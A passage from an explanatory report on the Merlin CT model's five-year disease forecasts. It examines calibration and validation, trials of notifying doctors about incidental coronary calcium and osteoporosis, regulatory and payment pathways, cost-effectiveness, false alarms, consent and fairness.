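With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. If a is below 0 while b is 1, the model overestimates everyone's risk. If b is below 1, the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. If a were −1 and b were 0.8, for example, a score of 0.40 would correspond to a true risk of 21%, and a score of 0.10 to a risk of 6%.

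Testing the forecasts at one other hospital isn't enough, because its scanners and patients might resemble Stanford's. The test should include several hospitals, some of which use thick slices or scan without contrast, and report results for each disease at each hospital. It should also report the AUROC within narrow age groups and the accuracy of forecasts based on age and sex alone. Otherwise, a lower AUROC at a hospital with a narrower range of ages could be mistaken for a failure of the model.

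Blankemeier and colleagues may already have enough scans for part of this work. Their second external site supplied 25,997. If the hospital can link those scans to later diagnosis codes, the site would provide about 1,000 patients who developed a given disease, assuming that 40% of the scans had usable labels for it and 10% of the labeled patients developed it.

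## Do patients benefit when doctors act on risks found in scans taken for other reasons?

Doctors prescribe far more cholesterol-lowering drugs when they learn that an old chest CT scan shows calcium in a patient's heart arteries. Reports of weak bones on routine scans probably lead to more treatment too. But no trial has established that acting on such incidental findings prevents heart attacks, fractures or deaths, and none appears to have tested a score like Merlin's.

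### What would a doctor do after a flag?

Before treating a patient who has a high Merlin score, a doctor needs an ordinary test to find out whether the patient already has the disease or a risk worth treating.

| Disease | Next step | Treatment | Evidence that earlier treatment helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | Blood pressure reading, repeated at home | Less salt, weight loss, blood pressure drugs | Strong: fewer strokes, heart attacks and deaths in randomized trials |
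| Diabetes | HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months | Weight loss, exercise, metformin | Strong for delaying diabetes in people with raised blood sugar, weak for preventing deaths through screening |
| Chronic kidney disease | Blood test of kidney function, urine test for albumin (a protein that leaks through damaged kidneys) | Blood pressure drugs that protect the kidneys, SGLT2 inhibitors | Strong once these tests are abnormal, but no screening trial has found less kidney failure |
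| Osteoporosis | DXA bone density scan | Bisphosphonates and other bone drugs | Strong: fewer fractures, including in a screening trial |
| Cardiovascular disease | Lipid (cholesterol) test and a standard risk estimate | Statins, stopping smoking, blood pressure control | Strong for statins in people at raised risk, unclear for screening with CT |
| Ischemic heart disease | Lipid test and questions about chest pain | Statins, plus drugs for symptoms | Strong for statins, weak for stents in people without symptoms |

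Most of this evidence comes from people whose tests had already found something wrong. Suppose Merlin flags a woman as at risk of hypertension, but her blood pressure is 118/76. No trial supports giving her blood pressure drugs, so her doctor can only offer general advice and measure again next year. If her reading were high, Merlin would have detected existing hypertension rather than forecast it.

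Diabetes is a partial exception because treatment can start before the disease does. In the Diabetes Prevention Program, a US trial of about 3,200 people with raised blood sugar, a weight-loss and exercise program reduced new cases by 58% over roughly three years. But participants qualified through a blood test, and someone with a high Merlin score may have normal blood sugar.

Finding a disease earlier also doesn't guarantee a longer life. The ADDITION-Cambridge trial followed about 20,000 patients at English medical practices who had a high risk of diabetes, according to a score based on their medical records. Over ten years, those whose practices offered diabetes screening were no less likely to die than those whose practices didn't.

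### Calcium in the heart's arteries

The best-studied incidental finding is calcium in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle. Doctors measure it with the Agatston score. For each deposit in each slice, they multiply the area in square millimeters by a factor from 1 to 4, which depends on the deposit's highest density. A 10 mm² deposit with a highest density of 350 HU has a factor of 3, so it adds 30 to the score. A total of 0 means no visible calcium, and a total above 400 means extensive deposits.

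NOTIFY-1, a randomized trial at Stanford, tested whether telling people about calcium in their coronary arteries changes their treatment. The team ran AI software on old chest scans from 2,113 patients with no known artery disease and no past statin prescription. The software found calcium in 424 of them. The team checked their charts, excluded many, and randomized the remaining 194. A radiologist confirmed the calcium in 173 of those.

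The team notified 86 of these patients and their primary care doctors. The message included an image of the patient's own calcium and the guideline advice on statins. Within six months, 51% of the notified patients had a statin prescription, compared with 7% of the 87 who received usual care. More of the notified patients also had tests for coronary artery disease, 15% compared with 2%. The trial was much too small and short to measure any effect on heart attacks.

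A newer trial in Boston had a similar result with a simpler message. Huck, Blair and colleagues (2026), in *AI Detection of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium to Enhance Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, randomized 660 patients whose chest scans from the previous three years showed coronary calcium. They notified only the doctors, through an alert in the medical record and an email. Most patients had little calcium, with a median score of 46.

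| Outcome after 12 months | Doctor notified (325 patients) | Usual care (335 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Started or stepped up lipid-lowering drugs | 62.7% | 19.1% |
| Average change in LDL cholesterol | −17 mg/dL | −4 mg/dL |
| Noninvasive imaging tests | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| Strokes | 2 | 1 |
| Deaths from cardiovascular disease | 4 | 1 |
| Deaths from any cause | 9 | 2 |

LDL is the form of cholesterol that builds up in artery walls. A fall in LDL is better evidence of benefit than a prescription, because a prescription lowers LDL only if patients take the drug. Notification led to more testing in NOTIFY-1 but not here, perhaps because these patients received no message.

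Deaths from any cause were significantly more common in the notified group (P = 0.035). Chance is the most likely explanation, because five of the nine deaths in that group were not cardiovascular, the numbers are very small, and the team compared more than a dozen outcomes. Nanox.AI, which makes the software, helped fund the study. According to Hall (2026), in *SCCT*, the trial is continuing at several hospitals, so larger numbers should settle the question.

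The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has studied coronary calcium in many more patients, but without notifying anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Opportunistic Coronary Calcium Screening in the Veterans Affairs National Healthcare* (2024), Hagopian, Strebel and colleagues trained software to outline coronary calcium and ran it on lung cancer screening scans from 8,052 people. Of these, 38% had a calcium score above 400. Of the 3,007 high scorers still alive at the end of follow-up, 920 (31%) were not taking lipid-lowering drugs. Notification could therefore have led to new treatment for about 11% of everyone scanned. The share would be lower in most other groups, because people who qualify for lung cancer screening have smoked heavily.

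Four cardiologists reviewed 531 of the high scorers and judged that 527 had enough calcium to justify lipid-lowering drugs. They saw only the slices on which the software had marked calcium, and many of the patients were probably taking the drugs already. The review is therefore a good check on the software, but it doesn't measure how many patients would benefit from a message.

Hagopian and colleagues also compared deaths among the high scorers. Within 11 months, 2.5% of those who had ever received a prescription for a lipid-lowering drug died, compared with 4.5% of those who hadn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and even a significant difference would be weak evidence that the drugs helped. Doctors rarely start a statin in someone who is dying of another disease, and a patient who dies soon after the scan has little time to receive a prescription.

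### Does more treatment mean fewer heart attacks?

The fall in LDL in the Boston trial allows a rough estimate. In the large statin trials, lowering LDL by 39 mg/dL reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth. Notification lowered it by 13 mg/dL more than usual care, so the expected reduction in events is

1 − 0.8^(13/39) = 0.07, or 7%.

If 50 of 1,000 such patients would otherwise have an event within five years, notifying their doctors would prevent three or four. That is a worthwhile benefit from sending an email, but a trial would need about 110,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

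Trials of higher-risk patients can be smaller because these patients have more events. Stanford planned one with 40,000 people whose lung cancer screening scans showed a calcium score above 100, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)*. One group would have received a notification with an image of the calcium, while the other group's doctors would have received a general reminder of the guidelines. The main outcome would have been death, heart attack or stroke over six years. Syfrah (2023), a site that republishes trial registrations, lists the trial as withdrawn as of February 2026 and gives no reason.

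Other trials measure treatment instead. NOTIFY-PICTURE tested whether real-time notification affected statin prescriptions, with results published in *Circulation* in November 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACCEL Lite* (2026). BiotechHunter's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial* lists only 202 participants. HEARTWISE-ASCVD, which hasn't started recruiting, is expected to enroll 120,000. That would be enough to measure heart attacks, but UCLA's *Health Enhanced Artery Risk Tracking With Widespread Implementation and Screening Effort* lists treatment and LDL as the trial's main questions. The comparison group will also receive the notification after six months, so the trial can't compare heart attacks between notified and unnotified patients over several years.

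Danish screening trials show that treatment can increase without a clear benefit. DANCAVAS 2 (European Society of Cardiology, 2025) randomized 31,268 men aged 60 to 64 and invited 5,946 of them to a screening visit. The visit included a CT scan for coronary calcium, blood pressure measurements, and blood tests for diabetes and high cholesterol. The results after a median of seven years were as follows.

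| Outcome | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started a statin | 44.3% | 30.3% |
| Started aspirin or a similar drug | 33.5% | 15.9% |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Death from any cause | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| Severe bleeding | 6.0% | 5.1% |

The differences in deaths and cardiovascular events could be due to chance, but the increase in severe bleeding probably isn't, and aspirin is the likely cause. AuntMinnie's *Cardiac screening including CT may not reduce mortality* reports that an earlier Danish trial of 46,526 men also found no significant difference in deaths.

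These trials don't rule out a useful benefit. More than a third of the invited men didn't attend screening, and the DANCAVAS 2 results are compatible with anything from 14% fewer deaths to 3% more. The men also had dedicated heart scans, not scans taken for other reasons. But the results do mean that a rise in statin prescriptions isn't enough to show that patients have fewer heart attacks, and that the harm depends on which drugs doctors prescribe.

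### Weak bones and broken vertebrae

Osteoporosis may be the best candidate for this kind of screening, because treatment prevents fractures and few people get tested. RSNA's *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis* reports that only one in five eligible patients is screened. Poole, Chappell and colleagues (2022), in *PHOENIX*, cite a trial that used clinical risk factors to choose people for bone density scans. Hip fractures fell by 28% over five years, or one fewer for every 111 people screened. This is a real benefit to patients, but the trial didn't use routine CT scans to find them.

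*PHOENIX-f*, a randomized feasibility trial at five UK hospitals, is the trial closest to Merlin's setting because its participants were waiting for an abdominal CT scan. They were women aged 65 or older and men aged 75 or older. They filled in the FRAX questionnaire on fracture risk, and the team randomized the 382 people whose risk was moderate or high.

| What the family doctor received | Patients needing treatment who reported taking it a year later |
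|---|---|
| Bone density and vertebral fractures measured on the scan, with advice on treatment | 36% |
| Questionnaire answers | 26% |
| Notice that the patient was in the study | 8% |

Most of the increase came with the questionnaire alone, which needs no scan. About 40 patients per group probably needed treatment and completed the follow-up. With so few patients, the 10-point difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, while the 28-point difference between the first and last probably isn't. The trial was far too small to compare fracture rates.

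The software found osteoporosis on 42% of the scans it could analyze. At follow-up, the team counted 329 survivors among the 382 patients, which suggests about one in seven died within a year. Some people who have an abdominal CT scan are too ill to benefit from a drug that prevents fractures several years later, and the same would be true of many patients flagged by Merlin.

Other programs look for vertebrae that have already broken. In the UK's ADOPT study, software checks routine CT scans for vertebral fractures, and hospitals refer the patients to fracture liaison services, which arrange treatment to prevent another break. The University of Oxford reports that participating hospitals identified up to six times as many patients with spine fractures as the national average. That comparison may overstate the software's effect, because hospitals that join such a study may already have better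 services than most.

The Health Research Authority's *AI-enableD bone health Optimisation osteoPorosis for Treatment* describes ADOPT as a historical, parallel cohort study, so it has no randomized comparison. According to *Impact of AI enabled vertebral fracture VF identification on Fracture* (2026), a paper from the program, finding more cases may not lead to more treatment when services are short of staff and money. For example, if a clinic that can see only 50 new patients a month is sent 300, most of them will have to wait.

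A Swedish study has a similar design. For four months, software checked chest and abdominal CT scans of people aged 50 or older, and the team is comparing the results with those from the same months a year earlier. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effectiveness of Implementation of Opportunistic AI-screening for Vertebral Fractures in Clinical Practice* lists a planned total of 10,500 patients. The study mainly tests whether doctors diagnose more fractures, which is only the first step toward preventing further ones.

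### Is a visible finding better than a risk score?

A doctor can check a calcium finding by looking at the scan. In NOTIFY-1, the radiologist couldn't confirm calcium in 21 of 194 patients, so without that check about one message in ten would have been wrong. The VA software marks each deposit it counts. Hagopian and colleagues show examples where it mistook calcium in the aorta for calcium in a coronary artery, which a doctor can spot quickly. In a separate study of 5,468 chest scans, software and radiologists agreed more than 90% of the time, but the cardiologist Ron Blankstein told Hall that someone must still check what the software has traced.

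Doctors can't check a Merlin forecast in the same way, because no mark on the scan corresponds to a diabetes score of 0.40. An HbA1c test can show whether the patient has diabetes now, but if the result is normal, the doctor can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the disease will develop later. Most flagged patients won't develop diabetes within five years.

A visible finding is also easier to explain, which may affect whether patients take their medicine. CorCal Outcomes, which the European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced in August, randomized 5,772 people without known artery disease to receive advice on statins based on either a coronary calcium scan or the Pooled Cohort Equations, the clinical risk score that preceded PREVENT. Among those advised to take a statin, 62% of the calcium group and 23% of the risk equation group kept taking it.

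The equations led to more than three times as many statin recommendations, but people followed them less often, so similar numbers probably took statins in the end. In the calcium group, 62 of every 100 people advised to take a statin did so, compared with about 70 of every 300 in the equation group. After 4.2 years, 2.7% of each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to open an artery. There were too few of these events to establish that the two methods work equally well.

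*Coronary artery calcium score*, a review, describes a similar pattern in ROBINSCA, a trial with 43,447 participants. Screening for calcium led to fewer recommendations for preventive drugs than traditional risk assessment did, and people were more likely to take the drugs. The screening didn't increase anxiety. Neither trial isolates the effect of seeing the calcium, because the two methods also chose different people for treatment. Still, Merlin's score would probably be harder to explain than the risk equations, which a doctor can explain by pointing to a patient's cholesterol or smoking.

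*Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT* reports that the 2026 American guideline on cholesterol treats incidental coronary calcium on an ordinary chest scan as objective evidence of early artery disease. The guideline recommends statins even for some people with little calcium. No such guideline exists for a high cardiovascular score from Merlin, so the doctor would still need to estimate the patient's risk in the usual way before deciding on a statin.

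Abdominal CT scans show the aorta but little of the coronary arteries. Health Tech World's *AI-enabled image analysis meant to catch one disease can reveal others* (2024) describes a New York study of 3,662 people who had an abdominal CT scan and a dedicated heart scan. Over three years, those with calcium in the aorta were 2.2 times as likely to have a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. The researchers don't yet know whether treating people because of this calcium would prevent such events.

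A risk score can combine many faint signs that a radiologist wouldn't report one by one. But GreenRFM, which was trained on ordinary findings such as atherosclerosis and low bone density, made forecasts about as accurate as Merlin's. If these findings account for most of the forecasts' accuracy, a hospital could report them directly, and the doctor would have something to check, explain and treat.

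### Has anyone tested a score like Merlin's?

No published trial appears to have tested Merlin's scores or any other five-year disease forecast from an abdominal CT scan. The closest is a randomized trial in Taiwan, described in AuntMinnie's *AI could improve DEXA screening for osteoporosis*. The trial used AI to estimate from ordinary chest X-rays who was likely to have osteoporosis, which radiologists can't reliably judge from these images. The software flagged 4,912 of 40,658 people as high risk. The team offered half of the flagged people a free DXA scan and gave the other half usual care.

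Of the 2,456 people offered the free scan, only 315 (12.8%) had it. Even so, doctors newly diagnosed osteoporosis in 272 people in this group, compared with 27 in the other group. If about 27 of the 272 would have been diagnosed anyway, roughly 245 of the 315 people scanned had osteoporosis, or nearly four in five. The flag was therefore useful because a reliable test followed it, even though nobody could check it on the X-ray. More people in the group offered the scan also started treatment.

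The large difference in diagnoses is weak evidence of better health, since offering people a test for a common disease that often goes undiagnosed will almost always produce more diagnoses. The trial didn't measure fractures, and it tested detection of existing disease rather than forecasting.

Cost can't be the main reason for the low uptake, according to an editorial published with the trial, because the scan was free. The editorial recommends better patient education. Practical help may matter as well. A US trial of 3,112 men in VA primary care used an electronic tool to identify those at risk of osteoporosis, and a nurse then coordinated their tests and encouraged treatment. Both screening and treatment increased significantly, according to I.M. Matters Weekly's *Remote bone health service increased osteoporosis screening in high-risk men* (2025).

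A trial of Merlin could use three groups, as PHOENIX-f did. Doctors in the first group would receive Merlin's flags, those in the second would receive flags based on age, sex and medical records, and those in the third would receive none. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether patients benefited from the forecast or just from extra tests.

Such a trial would have to be large. The earlier osteoporosis screening trial's results imply that screening lowered the five-year risk of hip fracture from about 3.2% to 2.3%. Detecting a difference of that size between Merlin's flags and no flags would take about 5,000 patients per group. The difference between Merlin's flags and flags from medical records would probably be smaller, so comparing those two would take many more.

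## What would it take to screen routine scans this way?

US hospitals can already buy software that measures calcium or bone strength on CT scans taken for other reasons. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people 65 or older, pays for some of it. Merlin's five-year forecasts are much further from routine use. They would need regulatory approval, and hospitals would need money and staff to follow up with the patients the software flags.

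### Why use existing scans?

Analyzing an existing scan adds no radiation and requires no extra visit. It could also reach people who skip checkups. A man who hasn't seen a family doctor for ten years may still get an abdominal CT scan in an emergency department for a kidney stone.

Ordinary screening misses many people. The bone researcher Mary Bouxsein told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that uptake of DXA scans is low partly because of poor access and a lack of awareness.

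The University of Texas Medical Branch uses software to look for calcium in the heart's arteries on routine chest scans. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Health systems are exploring AI-powered cardiac risk screening*, 11.7% of the patients had a clinically significant amount that nobody had addressed. Doctors treated one of them, a police officer with a blockage in a major heart artery, before he suffered permanent heart damage. These are the hospital's own early results, and we can't tell from one case how many patients benefit.

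Patients don't need a new scan to be screened this way, but those who are flagged still have to come in for a test. In the Taiwanese osteoporosis trial, only about one in eight people accepted a free DXA scan.

### How do regulators treat a forecast?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell software for medical use. The law exempts some software that only advises doctors, but not software that analyzes medical images. Most developers get what is called 510(k) clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If no similar product exists, they can ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo process.

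Software that marks or measures something visible usually has predecessors. Blankemeier and colleagues count 882 machine-learning devices that the FDA had cleared by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. To test software that marks findings, developers can run a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*, the FDA considers improved radiologist performance a safeguard against false positives and missed findings.

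A reader study can't validate a five-year forecast, because the disease may not exist yet. The developer needs patients whose later health is known.

The closest precedent is Allix5, software that uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's chance of breast cancer within five years. The FDA authorized it on May 30, 2025, after a review of almost nine months, and put it in class II, the middle of its three risk classes (FDA, 2025). The software isn't meant to diagnose or detect cancer, and doctors should consider its result only after the radiologist has finished interpreting the mammogram.

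The new category covers only breast imaging, so Merlin's forecasts would probably need their own De Novo request. But the conditions the FDA set for Allix5 suggest what it might require of Merlin.

| Condition for breast cancer forecasts | Merlin's five-year forecasts |
|---|---|
| Test patients who represent the intended users and are independent of the training data | Held-out patients, but from Stanford only |
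| A clinically justified way to decide who developed the disease | First diagnosis code, with no reported check against test results |
| An adjustment for patients whose records don't show when disease began | Patients whose records end too early are left out |
| Agreement between predicted and actual risks | Not reported |
| Results by site, demographic group and imaging system | Not reported |
| Consistent scores when equipment, settings or patient position change | Not reported |
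| A plan to monitor performance after launch | None yet, as Merlin is a research model |

Scanner differences could be a particular problem. In Merlin's training and validation data, 61% of the scans came from GE machines, 39% from Siemens and none from Canon. At one of the outside hospitals where the team tested Merlin on findings already present in the scans, 96% came from Canon. A company could limit its product to certain scanners. The Allix5 software, for example, accepts images from only two Hologic mammography systems.

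The European Union's Medical Device Regulation explicitly covers software for the prediction or prognosis of disease. Forecasts and measurements fall under the same rule if doctors use them to decide on diagnosis or treatment. The software is in class IIa by default, class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess the software in all three classes. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats such devices as high-risk and sets rules for their training data and human oversight.

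In Europe, the software's class therefore depends more on its intended use than on whether it measures or predicts. A forecast that only prompts a blood pressure reading might be in class IIa, while one that doctors use to choose heart drugs might be in a higher class.

### Which tools can hospitals already use?

Bunkerhill Health, a company that grew out of Stanford's center for AI in medicine, has nine FDA clearances, mostly for cardiovascular software. Two of its algorithms were the first cleared to measure calcium in the coronary arteries and the aortic valve on chest scans with contrast, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA clears Bunkerhill’s AI for chest CT*.

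Other tools work on abdominal scans. Nanox.AI's HealthOST, which the FDA cleared in 2022, measures the height and density of vertebrae. Biomechanical CT, from O.N. Diagnostics, estimates the strength of the spine or hip. The software divides the bone into small blocks, gives each a stiffness based on its density and calculates how much force the whole bone could bear.

### Is Merlin a product?

Blankemeier and colleagues released Merlin's weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company would still need regulatory approval to market the model for patient care. The scans can be used only for non-commercial research.

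According to NIH, the team hopes to use earlier approvals as precedents to get Merlin approved for simpler tasks soon, and plans to improve the model for harder ones, such as writing reports. Starting with simpler tasks makes sense because many earlier programs already outline organs or detect common findings. NIH doesn't mention a plan to seek approval for the forecasts.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an FDA application or clearance for Merlin. That doesn't rule out an application, because the FDA doesn't normally disclose pending ones.

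Three of Merlin's developers, Blankemeier, Chaudhari and their co-author Zhihong Chen, founded a company called Cognita. A subsidiary of the radiology group Radiology Partners bought it for $80 million, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology Partners acquires healthcare AI company for $80M*. Radiology Partners' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Acquires Cognita Imaging Inc* (2025) says the deal gives Cognita access to varied clinical data and long-term funding for development and regulatory authorization.

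The FDA has given its breakthrough device designation to Cognita's chest X-ray model, which drafts findings for radiologists to review, according to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*. The designation gives a developer closer contact with the FDA but isn't clearance, and it doesn't cover Merlin. Cognita is also extending its software to CT, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Mosaic Clinical Technologies’ AI breakthrough earns FDA “Breakthrough Device” designation*. This gives the team a possible route to market for CT models but also a financial interest in the field, so tests by independent teams are more important.

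### Who would pay?

Medicare now pays for one kind of opportunistic heart screening. The *April 2026 Update of the Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, introduces code G0680 for software that analyzes coronary or aortic valve calcium on chest CT scans. The payment is $15.50, according to Fierce Healthcare. Bunkerhill led the application and supported it with results from NOTIFY-1. Sean Bennett, the company's vice president of operations, said the code isn't "blanket approval" for broad screening programs and covers only some of their patients.

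Medicare pays far more for some analyses of dedicated heart scans. The hospital rate for Caristo's AI plaque analysis is $950.50, according to AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis*. That service examines a scan that a doctor ordered to investigate the heart's arteries, so it isn't directly comparable. A company selling Merlin's forecasts would probably be paid closer to $15.50.

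Medicare began covering biomechanical CT on October 5, 2026, for services going back to January 2024. Patients pay nothing, and the analysis can use existing scans, according to AuntMinnie's *New CPT codes established for biomechanical CT*. The coverage is for diagnosis, not monitoring, according to the American College of Radiology's *Legislation to Improve Lung Cancer Research for Women Advances*.

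Some private insurers refuse to pay for similar services. Cigna's *Bone Mineral Density Measurement* excludes AI analysis of existing CT scans for bone density, vertebral fractures or fracture risk. BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Bone Mineral Density Studies* advises caution about alternatives to DXA because no studies have shown that they can select patients who benefit from treatment. Insurers could make the same objection to Merlin. Neither Medicare policy would cover its forecasts, because one requires a calcium analysis of a chest scan and the other requires an estimate of bone strength.

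### Would it be worth the cost?

Economists usually measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. To compare a screening program with usual care, they calculate

cost per QALY = (cost with screening − cost without) / (QALYs with screening − QALYs without).

As a rough example, suppose Merlin costs $15.50 per scan and forecasts one disease, and each flagged patient needs a visit and a blood test that together cost $100. In the earlier group of 1,000 patients, 5% of whom develop the disease, the model flags 218 people, including 28 who later develop it. The total cost is $37,300, or about $1,330 for each of those 28 people.

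If early treatment gives each of these progressors 0.02 QALYs, about a week in full health, the program costs $67,000 per QALY. US analysts often consider anything below $100,000 to $150,000 good value. If the health gain is half as large, the cost per QALY doubles to $133,000. The example leaves out the cost of treatment, the savings from preventing disease and any harm from false alarms.

It also assumes that the hospital would otherwise do nothing, although the hospital could forecast disease from age, sex and medical records at almost no cost. Suppose such a forecast had an AUROC of 0.71. With the same number of false alarms, Merlin would find about four more patients per 1,000 who go on to develop the disease. The software and four extra follow-ups would cost $15,900, or about $199,000 per QALY gained. In a group where 15% develop the disease, Merlin would find about 12 more per 1,000,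 at $70,000 per QALY. If that forecast were as accurate as Merlin's, the software would add cost without benefit.

### False alarms and follow-up work

Nishith Khandwala, Bunkerhill's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that a large health system might analyze 100,000 scans and find 9,000 patients at risk. He said that giving the hospital a list of 9,000 names would not be enough.

Merlin could produce a longer list, since at the cutoff used earlier it would flag about 22,000 to 25,000 of every 100,000 patients for a single disease. If a nurse needed ten minutes to check each record, 22,000 flags would take about 3,700 hours, or two years of full-time work, before anyone contacted a patient. Much of the follow-up would fall on family doctors. Radiologists couldn't easily take it on, since Blankemeier and colleagues cite more than 1,800 open positions in a US workforce of about 32,000.

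A cheap test can identify many false alarms about present disease. For example, a lab can check one blood sample for both diabetes and reduced kidney function. Hospitals could also raise the cutoff, or ignore flags for patients with a recent normal test. Bunkerhill sells AI agents that review records, find patients who aren't taking statins and schedule appointments. The agents save staff time, but the clinic still needs enough appointments.

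The extra flags would add to a long list of other findings. Tankel, Mazor and colleagues (2026) write in *INFORM-CT* that radiologists see something unexpected on virtually every abdominal CT scan. They also tested whether Merlin could choose the follow-up that guidelines recommend for such findings.

| Organ | Scans | Random choice | Merlin alone | INFORM-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 168 | 10% | 12.5% | 63% |
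| Pancreas | 188 | 7% | 11% | 41% |
| Kidney | 98 | 17% | 49% | 60% |

INFORM-CT uses a language model to turn the guidelines into a program, which measures organs and growths with other software and uses Merlin only to label features that are hard to measure. When tested alone, Merlin had to match the whole scan with long descriptions of possible decisions, a task very different from its training. The test suggests that a screening program should base follow-up on fixed rules rather than let Merlin choose, though it didn't evaluate the five-year forecasts.

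### Overdiagnosis, anxiety and insurance

Overdiagnosis means finding a disease that would never have harmed the patient. For example, an 84-year-old woman with slightly reduced kidney function may die of something else long before her kidneys cause trouble. A confirmatory test doesn't solve this, because she does have reduced kidney function. The program could instead exclude people who are unlikely to live long enough to benefit. This would matter for abdominal scans, since about one in seven participants in PHOENIX-f seem to have died within a year.

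Patients with a high score and normal test results may also worry about a disease they don't have. In ROBINSCA, screening for coronary calcium didn't increase anxiety, but participants knew they were being screened for heart disease. Someone who came to the hospital with a kidney stone may react differently to an unexpected diabetes forecast. Doctors could tell patients only about forecasts that lead to a useful test or treatment.

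A low score can cause harm too. The FDA's order for Allix5 lists the danger that patients will mistake a low risk for almost no risk and skip standard screening. At the cutoff used earlier, Merlin would not flag 44% of patients who develop a disease. Hospitals would need to make clear that patients who aren't flagged should still get their routine tests.

Risk scores could also affect insurance. US law prevents most health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their medical history. Life, disability and long-term care insurers have more freedom and often ask for medical records, so a high score might raise someone's premium even if the disease never develops. Federal protection for genetic information doesn't cover a forecast from a CT scan. Hospitals could record only confirmed diagnoses, but then other doctors wouldn't know about the forecast.

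### Should hospitals ask patients first?

Stanford's ethics board allowed the team to develop Merlin without asking each patient for consent, because the study used existing records. Blankemeier and colleagues cite the view that hospitals can responsibly reuse such data to benefit future patients and society. That argument concerns research on data stripped of personal details, but in a screening program the hospital would use the model to learn something new about a particular person and then contact them.

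The case for asking patients to consent is weaker when the software measures something visible, because radiologists already look for unexpected findings across the whole scan without getting consent for each one. The case is stronger for a five-year diabetes forecast, because radiologists don't normally make one and some patients may not want to know.

With an opt-in system, the hospital would analyze scans only for patients who agreed beforehand. This gives patients the most control, but people who skip checkups, whom the program most needs to reach, may also ignore the form. An opt-out system would include everyone who didn't refuse, which is fair only if the hospital explains the program clearly. Someone in severe pain in an emergency department can hardly consider the question, but the hospital keeps the scan, so it can ask a few days later.

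### Would the program be fair?

The program would reach only people who have CT scans, and they are generally older and sicker than average. The roughly 30 million abdominal and pelvic CT examinations in the United States in 2023 covered at most about 9% of the population.

The program could help people with poor access to care by finding those whom ordinary screening misses, since emergency departments scan many patients who have no regular doctor. But if only well-insured patients can get the follow-up tests, the program could widen existing gaps.

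Merlin's training labels could also make it less fair, because patients get a diagnosis code only if they see a doctor. In a hypothetical example, 20% of people in each of two groups develop diabetes within five years. Doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in the first group but only 60% in the second, which has poorer access to care. As a result, 18% of the first group and 12% of the second have a diabetes code. A model that learned these rates perfectly would underestimate the risk in both groups, but by much more in the second.

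Blankemeier and colleagues report no forecasting results by sex, age or ethnicity. The test set, estimated earlier at 1,243 scans, should be large enough to compare women with men. For women, the 95% interval around the average AUROC for a single disease would be about ±0.06.

The forecasts are hard to check for smaller racial groups. Only 5% of the patients in the Stanford collection described themselves as Black, so the test set probably includes about nine Black patients who went on to develop a typical disease. An AUROC of 0.757 would then have an interval of about ±0.19, too wide to show whether the forecast works well or barely works. Only 65 of the 18,321 patients were Native American. Many patients' ethnicity is unknown, which makes every comparison less reliable.

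One outside dataset that the team used to test Merlin on present findings wouldn't help much in testing its forecasts for smaller racial and ethnic groups. Of the dataset's 5,804 patients, 79% were non-Hispanic White, 270 were Black and 87 were Asian. Researchers would probably have to combine scans and later diagnoses from several hospitals that serve more diverse populations.
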